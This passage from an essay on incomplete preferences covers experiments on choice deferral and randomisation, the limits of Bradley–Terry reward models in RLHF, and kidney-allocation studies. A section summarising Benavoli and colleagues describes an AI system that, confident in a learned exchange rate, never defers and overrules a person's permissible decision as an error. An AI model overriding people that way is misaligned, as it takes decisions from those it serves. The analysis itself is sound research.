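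When asked about contraception, people were more likely objecting to taking it away from someone than stating what it was worth. Read as prices, the answers would imply that most of the Kenyans put a finite value on a child's life but that nearly everyone valued one woman's access to contraception above any amount of cash. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* notes that people engaged well with questions about family planning when interviewers instead asked what it was worth to them and helped them imagine the situation.

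### No rate, a high rate or an objection

Someone who refuses $10 million might accept $20 million. But even a person who would refuse any sum could be measuring everything on one scale, like the worker who would take a small risk of death for $1,000 but a 10% risk for no sum at all. If a respondent valued each extra dollar less than the last, and valued no sum as much as a child's life, they would be a never-switcher in the survey but could still accept small risks for money. Attah's remark suggests another possibility, that a person ranks options by lives first and considers money only to break ties, and so can rank any two options without having an exchange rate between lives and money.

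The distrust of cash programmes, the reluctance to cause harm and the answers about contraception suggest that many refusers objected to something about the trade besides its terms. An analyst who treats their refusals as very high prices will overstate the value they place on a life. The survey recorded reasons for only some refusers, so it can't show how many objected in this way.

The refusals don't show that lives and money are unranked in the sense of Raz's two careers, because a person who finds neither option better has no reason to choose the child every time. An experimenter who wants to find people who rank neither option higher has to look for hesitation.

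### Paying to put off a choice

Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either, so she shouldn't pay even a cent to avoid deciding, but someone who can't rank them might. In *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects postpone a choice between risky options for a small cost. They found that preferences were significantly incomplete. The cost helps distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options, as the bonus does in the small-improvement test.

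Uncertainty about one's own tastes is a serious rival explanation. Someone choosing between a safe $10 and a gamble may not know whether she will feel more or less adventurous tomorrow, and may pay to postpone the choice until she finds out. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that a preference for keeping options open can come from uncertainty about future tastes, even if the person will have a complete ranking when she chooses. Experimenters could test this explanation by letting people pay to postpone repeatedly, since someone who is waiting to learn her tastes should eventually stop paying.

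People also pay to wait for news that would make no difference to most of them. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of the students told they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told they had failed. But when the result was due in two days, only 32% would buy at once, and 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Tversky and Shafir thought the students lacked a clear reason to go until they knew whether they would be celebrating or consoling themselves.

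*Choice under Conflict* (1992) showed that a second good option can make people put off a purchase. When a shop had a popular Sony CD player on sale for $99, 66% of people would buy it and 34% would wait to learn more. When the shop also had a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% would wait. If everyone had a complete ranking and waiting was equally attractive in both cases, adding the Aiwa could not have increased the share who waited. But two bargains in one shop might suggest that there are more elsewhere, and so make waiting more attractive. When the second player was plainly inferior, only 24% would wait, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation that any second option makes people stop and think.

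Letting people defer a choice may also make the choices they do make more consistent. In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes, Carlos Cueva, Georgios Gerasimou and Matúš Tejiščák had people choose among real goods. Some had to choose every time, while others could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. One would expect this if forced choices include arbitrary picks between unranked options, though people may also defer when a decision would take too much effort and they are likely to make a mistake.

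### Offering a bonus to switch

An experimenter can also give someone one of two lottery tickets and offer her a small bonus to swap it for the other. If she is indifferent between them, she should take the bonus whichever ticket she started with. If she would keep either ticket, she may not rank one against the other. But she may also be attached to what she already owns, or afraid of regretting the swap if the first ticket wins.

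Santiago Sautua tried to separate regret from indecision in *Does Uncertainty Cause Inertia in Decision Making?* (2017). Participants chose between two real gambles, one of which was the default, under conditions designed to change how much each motive mattered. They often kept the default, and Sautua found that regret and indecision caused by unknown odds were equally important. So refusing to swap does not by itself show that someone has no ranking.

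### Leaving the choice to a coin

Someone who can't rank two options might let chance decide. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tested this in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019) by offering participants a risky bet, whose odds they knew, and an ambiguous bet, whose odds they didn't. Participants could choose either bet or let a random device choose, and the experimenters varied the risky bet's odds.

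Suppose those odds rise from 30% to 70% in steps of five percentage points. A person with complete preferences who wants the best chance of winning may be indifferent at one step, say 45%. At 50% the risky bet has improved, so she should strictly prefer it. If she uses the random device at 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, indifference can't explain all four choices. Many participants left the choice to chance at more than one step.

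Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found a similar pattern with ordinary gambles in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked about 80 students some questions three times in a row, after telling them that the questions would repeat. Still, 71% gave different answers to the same question at least once. Almost all of these changes came on hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better, and many of these students said afterwards that they had varied their answers on purpose. In another part of the experiment, 29% paid a small sum at least once to have a coin decide.

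These students can't have forgotten their first answer, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within a minute. A wish to save effort doesn't explain the varied answers either, because repeating an answer is at least as easy as changing it. But it could explain why some people paid for a coin flip, since a few cents is a low price for not having to think.

Hedging is harder to rule out. In standard expected utility theory, a fair coin toss between A and B is worth

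U(coin) = ½U(A) + ½U(B),

which can't be more than the better of the two, so nobody should pay for it. But a person can break this rule and still have complete preferences. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat but would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either, because the coin gives both a fair chance. She ranks all three options, with the coin at the top. Likewise, someone who chooses gamble A twice and gamble B once may simply like the mixture better than either gamble alone.

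Yoram Halevy, David Walker-Jones and Lanny Zrill examine the hedging explanation in *Difficult Decisions* (2023). They work out which choices are consistent with very general kinds of complete preferences, including many that break the rules of expected utility. Choices that broke those rules were usually inconsistent with these more general preferences too, and people who made such choices were more likely to randomise deliberately. Hedging is therefore unlikely to explain all of the randomising, although some people clearly like to hedge.

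### Letting people say that they can't rank

The most direct method is to let people say they have no ranking and give them a reason to be honest. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti had subjects rank gambles over money and let them leave pairs unranked. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then chose a gamble for that person based on the estimates. Subjects therefore had a reason to report the rankings they had and no reason to invent others.

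In an experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti, about 40% of subjects left some gambles unranked, though not often. They did so at similar rates whether their beliefs about the odds were precise, their beliefs were vague, or they knew the odds exactly. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. Subjects also contradicted themselves more when they had to choose than when they could leave gambles unranked. Counting indirect signs such as these contradictions, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98% of subjects may have had some incomplete preferences.

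The 40% figure is better evidence than the 98% figure. The 98% depends on treating inconsistencies as signs of missing rankings, but careless people with complete preferences are also inconsistent. Even the 40% may include people who had a ranking but didn't want to work it out. A defender of hidden rankings, like Regan, could say that people who thought hard and still didn't know also had a ranking.

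The designs have different weaknesses, so an explanation that fits one result may not fit another:

| Design | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to postpone | Indifference | Waiting to learn one's tastes, fear of regret, saving effort |
| A bonus for swapping | Indifference | Attachment to what one has, fear of regret |
| A random device offered at many different odds | Indifference | Hedging, saving effort |
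| The same question three times in a row | Forgetting, changing tastes, saving effort | Indifference, hedging |
| Paying for a coin toss | Indifference | Hedging, saving effort, avoiding responsibility |
| Leaving options unranked when pay depends on the answers | Hedging by choosing a mixture | Uncertainty about one's tastes, saving effort |

Indifference, hedging and effort can't account for the results on their own. Uncertainty about one's own tastes is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it can be hard to distinguish from having no ranking. Someone who says "I don't know which I prefer" may have a preference she hasn't discovered, or she may have no ranking of the options at all. More time and experience should reduce her hesitation in the first case but may not in the second, so an experimenter could let people sample both options for weeks and see whether they still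 hesitate.

Most of these experiments used gambles over money, where the one-scale view should be most likely to hold. If many people can't rank two bets that pay out in dollars, they probably can't always rank lives against wetland. But these results don't show how often people are unable to rank moral values, because gambles are unfamiliar and hard to evaluate, while some moral choices, such as saving Johnny or keeping the $1 million, seem easy to almost everyone. A better test would give people the planner's choice between ten lives and 100 hectares of wetland, let them pay to postpone it or toss a coin, and then ask again with an eleventh life.

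## What a reward learner can and cannot infer from choices

Deferring a choice, or paying to have a coin decide it, is a sign that a person may have no ranking of the options. Most reward learners never receive this evidence, because developers usually ask people to pick one of two options and record only which one they picked.

### From choices to scores

Developers of language models collect such data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is often itself a language model whose final layer outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

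To connect scores with choices, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the basis of the most common training objective). The model gives each option a positive strength h and assumes that someone choosing between A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = h(A) / [h(A) + h(B)].

The odds of A against B are therefore h(A)/h(B). If the reward r is the natural logarithm of h, the log-odds equal the difference in reward:

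ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B).

An option that scores one point higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is chosen 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, each option is chosen half the time.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the model gave the chosen option a probability of p, the adjustment is proportional to 1 − p, so surprising choices move the scores most. When the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. Only differences in reward affect the predictions, so adding five points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

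Like any method that scores options with single numbers, the formula gives every pair a ranking or a tie before any data arrive. Since the odds are ratios of strengths, the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. So if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. Raz's example breaks this rule if a person picks at random between law and music. The clarinettist's life then counts as tied with both the lawyer's life and a better-paid lawyer's life, so the two lawyers' lives should also tie, but the better-paid one is plainly better.

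*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a set of choice rates fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly when each option can be given a positive score such that, for every pair people compared, the odds of choosing one option over the other equal the ratio of their scores. Human choices need not meet this condition.

### Four planners

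The planner who weighs lives against wetland has values that permit any rate from 5 to 20 hectares per life. Suppose a learner keeps offering her ten lives against different areas of wetland. She always saves the lives when the area is below 50 hectares, and always keeps the wetland when it is above 200. Between those areas, her values don't rank the options, so the data depend on how she picks. She might toss a coin each time, or always choose the lives, or always the wetland, out of habit.

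Another planner has a single rate of 10 but makes random errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes. She values a life at 0.4 points and a hectare at 0.04. The table gives the chance that each planner saves the ten lives.

| Area of wetland | Tosses a coin inside her range | Has one rate of 10, with errors | Defaults to lives | Defaults to wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hectares | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
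| 75 hectares | 50% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 hectares | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 150 hectares | 50% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 hectares | 0% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |

The coin-tosser's choice rate stays at 50% from 50 to 200 hectares, while the error-prone planner's falls along an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at 100 hectares.

Suppose the learner asks equally often about every area from 0 to 250 hectares, then estimates how many points each planner gives to a life and to a hectare. It uses the results to predict a new choice, between 20 lives and 300 hectares. (Twenty lives are worth between 100 and 400 hectares on the range, so these options are unranked too.)

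| Planner | Rate the learner infers | Predicted chance of saving the 20 lives | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 12.5 | 27% | 50% |
| Has one rate of 10, with errors | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| Defaults to lives | 20 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Defaults to wetland | 5 | Nearly 0% | 0% |

The three planners with a range have the same values, but the learner assigns them rates of 12.5, 20 and 5. It still predicts the choices of the two who follow a default very well. If the planner assigned 20 favours lives by default, she will act like someone with that rate in every choice of this kind. But she may instead be accepting whichever programme comes first on the form, and the lives may always have come first. In that case, if the new form starts with the wetland, she will accept it, and the learner's near-certain prediction will be wrong.

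A default also looks like a strong preference. The planner who defaults to lives always chooses ten lives over 190 hectares of wetland, so the Bradley–Terry model can always fit her choices better by widening the gap between the two scores. The gap will keep growing until something in the training procedure stops it. The learner cannot record that she wouldn't mind if someone else picked the wetland.

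The coin-tosser's rate of 12.5 also depends partly on which questions the learner asks. If it asks only about 40, 150 and 250 hectares, she always saves the lives at 40, saves them half the time at 150 and never saves them at 250, and the best-fitting rate is 15. If it asks about 60 hectares instead of 150, the best-fitting rate is 6. Each model fits its own data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits perfectly, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real choice rates, giving more weight to the pairs that people compared more often.

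In the extreme case where people compare only lives with lives and wetland with wetland, the data contain no exchange rate between the two. The learner will find out that more is better in both cases, but adding any number of points to all the wetland scores wouldn't change its predictions. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about reward models, where scores from different domains have no common basis if people never compared answers across them. The model will still produce scores that can be subtracted from each other, but people's choices don't determine the difference.

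### Questions that would separate the planners

A learner can distinguish the coin-tosser from the error-prone planner by asking a few well-chosen questions. If the learner raises the number of lives from ten to 15 and keeps the alternative at 100 hectares, the planner with a rate of 10 should save the lives 88% of the time. The coin-tosser will still save them half the time, because at her lowest permissible rate 15 lives are worth 75 hectares. Repeating questions also helps. The error-prone planner saves ten lives 83% of the time against 60 hectares and 4% of the time against 180, so twenty answers to each question would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

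The learner can also ask the coin-tosser to choose between two areas of wetland. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a person who chooses x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always chooses y over z. If she randomised only between options she thought equally good, she would have to think y and z equally good too. The coin-tosser is such a person when x is ten lives, y is 180 hectares and z is 60 hectares. A learner that gave each programme its own score could match her flat curve perfectly by scoring all three the same, but it would then wrongly predict that she tosses a coin between 180 hectares and 60.

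This question isn't conclusive by itself. As *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* observes, a comparison is easy when one option is at least as good in every respect, and harder when it involves a trade-off. A planner with a single rate could therefore make no errors when comparing areas of wetland, but many when trading wetland against lives. Her errors should still become rarer the further the wetland is from 100 hectares. For her curve to be almost flat between 50 and 200, she would have to make so many errors that she also often chose badly at 25 or 250, which the coin-tosser never does.

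As with the workers offered extra pay for risk, pooling several people's answers hides the difference. If one planner always uses a rate of 5 and another always uses a rate of 20, their combined choice rate between 50 and 200 hectares is the same flat line as the coin-tosser's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. For example, ranking ten lives, 60 hectares and 180 hectares can distinguish the planners from a coin-tosser. The planner with a rate of 20 always puts the lives first and the one with a rate of 5 always puts them last, while a coin-tosser sometimes puts them in the middle.

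Small improvements and repeated questions don't expose a planner who defaults to lives, because her answers stay the same. The learner could reverse the order of the form, or tell her that the wetland programme will go ahead unless she pays a little to switch. At 100 hectares, someone with a real rate of 20 thinks the lives are worth twice as much as the wetland and should pay, while someone who was only following a default may not. The learner could also let people choose both options or neither. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) examines which kinds of choice data could separate indifference from indecision, and states at the outset that the answer is far from obvious once preferences may be incomplete.

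### What no amount of watching can settle

Better questions don't remove every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour π as the result of a reward function R, which represents her values, and a decision procedure p, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. A learner that could predict her behaviour perfectly would still have to work out which of the pairs satisfying p(R) = π is the right one.

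Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some procedure would turn it into the same behaviour. For example, a planner who saves ten lives instead of 100 hectares of wetland may have a rate of 20 hectares per life and choose well. She may have a rate of 5 and a bias towards options that help people. Or she may prefer the wetland and always pick the option she likes least. The last explanation seems implausible, but it fits equally well, because reversing both her values and the way she acts on them leaves her behaviour the same.

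Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that reproduces her behaviour needs only a short addition to create a reward function that gives one point to whatever she does and zero to everything else. A realistic account of her values and biases has to specify more, so it will be longer. Reversing all the values in that account will leave its length about the same. The argument is partly informal and assumes a reasonable programming language, but it explains why a learner needs some assumptions about how people's values relate to their actions that it can't get from watching them.

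People make such assumptions about one another all the time, so the result doesn't make inference hopeless. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort sensibly. That would rule out a planner who picks what she likes least. It wouldn't settle the question of common scales, though, because it fits both a firm rate of 20 and a range with a default. When either option is acceptable, following a default is a sensible way to save effort.

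Ambiguity about a reward function is harmless when all the functions that fit the data would lead to the same result in the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), uses this test and works out which reward functions remain possible after a learner has seen unlimited data of various kinds. One harmless change gives a system points when it enters a situation and takes them back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. This alters many individual rewards but never changes which course of action is best.

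Their test also applies to exchange rates. Suppose a planner who makes no errors chooses to save ten lives over 80 hectares, but 120 hectares over ten lives. Her exchange rate could be anywhere from 8 to 12 hectares per life. A system needs to know the rate more precisely only if it may have to compare ten lives with an area between 80 and 120 hectares, such as 100.

These guarantees also depend on people choosing the way the learner assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices generated by that model would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. The coin-tosser's choices don't come from a Bradley–Terry model, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

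### Wang's three explanations of a choice

The philosopher Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that learners face this problem even with ordinary, sensible people. Someone who goes on holiday to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have had no ranking of the two cities and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. Wang holds that an AI system trained on her behaviour can't tell these explanations apart, and more generally that nobody can clearly distinguish unranked options from equal or uncertain ones from choices alone.

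Wang is right about a single choice. If the learner knows only that the planner saved ten lives and gave up 100 hectares, all three explanations fit. But the coin-tosser's full record shows that she has no settled preference between ten lives and 100 hectares, since she picks each half the time. Nor does she consider them equally good, since she still picks each half the time when offered 15 lives instead of ten. Eliaz and Ok (2006) had already argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choice behaviour can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, contrary to the common belief among economists that the preferences choices reveal must be complete. So Wang's general claim is too strong as applied to equality.

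The claim is more convincing about uncertainty. A planner might have a true rate, know only that it lies between 5 and 20, and toss a coin whenever that range doesn't settle a choice. Her record of choices would be identical to the coin-tosser's, at least until she learned more about her rate.

A learner can detect that a preference was formed by deliberation only if it observes choices made before the preference settled. Before the planner deliberates, her choices between 50 and 200 hectares may vary, and afterwards they may all fit a rate of 12. A learner that observes only her later choices will see only the rate of 12. This seems to do little harm if the learner's job is to act for her from now on, because she now stands by that rate. It becomes a problem if the learner treats her rate as a fact about lives and wetland and applies it to someone who started from the same range and settled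 on 7.

Wang also doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would fix the problem, because people would need to distinguish having no ranking from being indifferent or unsure, and few have thought about the difference. That objection to the button is fair, but the planner can answer one question about ten lives and another about 15 without understanding incommensurability, so the learner can get much of the same information from her choices.

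A system also can't recognise a hard choice just from its own prediction being close to 50%. Wang makes this point about entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. A reward model will predict 50% for two identical answers, two answers it knows little about, and two answers that people can't rank.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

A person who has no ranking can also appear to be bad at choosing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse someone who judges options by two utility functions and whom a developer forces to choose even when the two disagree. To choose, she adds the utilities together using a weight, but she draws a slightly different weight each time. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on the two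 utilities, with a minus sign where x is worse. The probability that she picks x is then approximately

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (another S-shaped curve), t is her average weight on the first utility and τ measures how much the weight varies. To the learner, she looks like someone who has one utility function, with weights t and 1 − t, and makes errors in applying it. The apparent errors are larger when the two values pull in opposite directions, because |Δ₁ − Δ₂| is then larger.

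The planner can produce a similar pattern. If she draws a new rate for each choice instead of tossing a coin, with every rate from 5 to 20 equally likely, her chance of saving ten lives falls steadily from 100% at 50 hectares to 67% at 100, 33% at 150 and zero at 200. A reward model with a rate of 12.5 and some noise would fit this fairly well. A range can therefore produce patterns other than the flat line that identifies the coin-tosser, which is a better argument for Wang's position than the single holiday.

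Benavoli and colleagues mainly study what a system does after it has learned from someone's choices. In their model, it can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she approves or stops the plan. Deferring is always the best policy if she makes no errors and the system is uncertain about her utility. If the system is certain of her utility and she makes errors, deferring is never the best policy, because she could only make the outcome worse. In 1,000 simulations in which the system learned from 30 noisy preferences, the version that kept only its single best estimate never deferred.

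Forcing people to choose can therefore lead a system to overrule them without good reason. Suppose it has learned, with high confidence, a rate of 12.5 hectares per life. If the planner wants to keep 100 hectares rather than save ten lives, the system will calculate that ten lives are worth 125 hectares and treat her decision as an error, even though her values permit it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start", because developers usually collect preferences without letting people report that they can't compare the options.

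This conclusion goes somewhat further than the proof. The formula assumes that the person's weight varies only a little around an average she intends to use, so she almost has a single exchange rate. It doesn't cover a planner who favours no rate between 5 and 20, although Benavoli and colleagues say that other ways of resolving a forced choice have similar effects. The system also fails to defer only because it is certain about her utility. A system that stayed uncertain might still ask her, even if its model of her included errors.

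### The case for a single number

Defenders of scalar rewards can reply that an agent has to choose. If the planner's values permit any rate from 5 to 20 hectares per life, a system that uses 12.5 will save ten lives when the wetland is smaller than 125 hectares and keep the wetland when it is larger. Sen's standard justifies each choice, and using one rate throughout avoids waste.

That is a strong argument for letting a system act on one rate, and it may be enough for fast decisions. Wang accepts that a self-driving car can't hand control back to a passenger whenever two manoeuvres are hard to compare. But the argument works only if the learned rate is within the permissible range, and it doesn't justify the system overruling a planner who would have used a different rate in that range.

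A single number is also a practical summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize reward learning, acknowledge that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance about options that weren't on it. They still regard utility functions as approximations at best, because such functions cannot represent preferential gaps. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

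Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then puts those evaluations on a common scale as far as she can in the circumstances, and then decides, possibly with some options still unranked. The planner would count lives and hectares, apply whatever range of rates she accepts, and only then toss her coin. This model describes her better than a reward function does, but the learner has to infer more hidden parts from the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing knowledge. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Decisions by a health service that has published a rate for them would be a reasonable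 example.

Chang's distinction between commensurable and comparable provides another defence. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, accepts that helpfulness and harmfulness may have no common unit, but argues that people can still compare answers by a covering value such as benefit to humanity. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it, even if nobody can say how many points of harm cancel a point of help. The post therefore recommends asking people which answer is better overall and learning one reward from their replies, instead of adding separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness.

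This makes sense when people can rank the answers. It doesn't help when they can't, and the post assumes that any answer is better than, worse than or equal to any other. The Bradley–Terry model also assigns a number to the gap between any two answers, so reward points become the common unit that the post was meant to avoid.

Developers can limit the damage from near-ties by penalising the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Under the usual penalty, which Liu and colleagues describe, training at the theoretical optimum multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A rather than answer B by e^([r(A) − r(B)]/τ), where this τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1, a lead of 0.1 points raises the odds of A by only about 11%, so it matters little that the reward model ranked two answers that people couldn't rank. But if τ is 0.05, the same lead raises the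 odds more than sevenfold.

### Uncertainty in place of a range

A more sophisticated learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. It might give some probability to every rate from 5 to 20 hectares per life, much like the planner's range. If the system acts only when every possible rate leads to the same choice, and otherwise asks her, the distribution and the range are equivalent in practice. The system will save 21 lives rather than keep 100 hectares, but it will ask her if the number of lives is 10, 11 or 15. Wang's own remedy is similar, since it requires several reward functions to agree.

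The equivalence fails if the system acts on an average, because the average depends on the unit, as the percentages of permissible rates did. If the system assigns equal probability to all rates from 5 to 20 hectares per life, a life is worth 12.5 hectares on average, and the system will save ten lives rather than keep 100 hectares of wetland. If it assigns equal probability to all rates from 0.05 to 0.2 lives per hectare, which is the same range in the other unit, a hectare is worth 0.125 lives on average, or one life for every 8 hectares, and the system will keep the wetland.

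More data can also remove the learner's uncertainty without removing the range. If the learner assumes that the coin-tosser has one rate and makes Bradley–Terry errors, each answer will make it more confident. After 100 answers about areas spread evenly from 0 to 250 hectares, it will be about 95% sure that her rate is between roughly 10 and 15. After 10,000 answers, it will be equally sure that the rate is between about 12.3 and 12.7. By then its estimate will give it no reason to consult her about ten lives and 100 hectares, although she is still tossing a coin. A learner that checked its predictions could detect the problem, since the fitted curve gives her a 78% chance of saving ten lives instead of 60 hectares and she does so only half the time. But it would have to consider that she may have no single rate.

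Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a learner that can attribute several utility functions to a person and also be uncertain about each. More data may then establish the ends of the planner's range, at 5 and 20, without narrowing the range to a single value.

The difference also matters when the learner asks her for her rate. If she already has one, the learner can find it out from her answer. If she has only a range, she has to decide how to answer, and she may settle on a rate in doing so. A learner that then treats her answer as evidence of a rate she had all along will wrongly conclude that some of her earlier choices were mistakes.

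## Tests of reward learning with indecision, disagreement and measured exchange rates

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Algorithms already help match kidney donors with patients, so a learner trained on people's answers could affect who gets a transplant.

### Letting people flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave two groups 15 of these choices. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

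| Answer | Had to pick | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| The patient most people favoured | 83% | 62% |
| The other patient | 17% | 8% |
| Flip a coin | Not offered | 30% |

If people flipped a coin only when they thought the patients equally deserving, those who had to pick should have split evenly in such cases, and the favoured patients would have received about 77% of the forced choices. They received 83%, a statistically significant difference. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin flips would have become choices of the favoured patient if people had been forced to pick.

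Many people therefore leaned towards one patient but didn't want that to decide the matter. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, the overwhelming majority of people who had to choose picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a firm preference against the fourth drink. The people who flipped may still have had a complete ranking, in which flipping the coin ranked above choosing either patient, like the mother with one treat and two children.

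In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared explanations for the coin flips. The 132 participants each made 40 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and 106 participants flipped a coin at least once.

| When the person flips a coin | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
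| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better in every respect | 0 |

No explanation fitted everyone. A neural network fitted another 30 people best, and standard models with no special account of indecision fitted the other six best. But the network did so mainly by memorising people's answers. On new questions, it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 32%, no better than guessing among the three options, while the two most successful explanations gave it about 43%.

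The zero in the last row counts against an extreme view of incommensurability. Someone with no exchange rates between age, drinking and dependants would flip a coin whenever each patient had some advantage, and that model fitted nobody best. But the other four models all assign each patient a single overall score, so none of them describes a person with a range of permissible rates, and we can't tell from the survey how many such people there were.

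### Asking the same question again

Several of the same researchers then tested whether people's answers stay the same over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated six kidney choices over ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people. People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when almost everyone agreed which patient should get the kidney, and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases.

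Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would give the more common answer about 59% of the time, so most people were not answering at random. But 47 of the 52 changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In the controversial cases, they changed their answers more often when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar scores.

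Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether that person's models agreed. A learner trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable than the median on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. Its predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse with time after training.

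How a developer should respond depends on why people changed. Those who gave the most stable answers came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. They may have become tired, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, like the planner who settled on a rate by making decisions, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

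These studies don't show whether people lacked a ranking in the hard cases or just made random errors. Repeating the cases with a slightly longer life expectancy for one patient would help separate the two explanations.

### One reward for several people

Developers often pool answers from many people and fit one reward to all of them. Keswani and colleagues trained a language model this way, using half of everyone's answers. It predicted people's choices less accurately than models trained on each person separately, even for the people whose answers were most stable. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also found individual models did better than group models on two datasets.

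In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained what a pooled reward represents when people's choices depend on something the learner can't see, such as their different priorities. If every pair of options comes up equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter prefers it to another option. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is because the best fit matches each option's actual total number of wins, and an option with a higher fitted reward always has more predicted wins.

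Suppose three planners have precise exchange rates of 11, 12 and 5 hectares of wetland per life. A learner collects each planner's comparisons of every pair among four programmes. The table gives the number of comparisons each programme wins.

| Programme | Planner with a rate of 11 | Planner with a rate of 12 | Planner with a rate of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 hectares | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
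| Save 10 lives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep 90 hectares | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep 60 hectares | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

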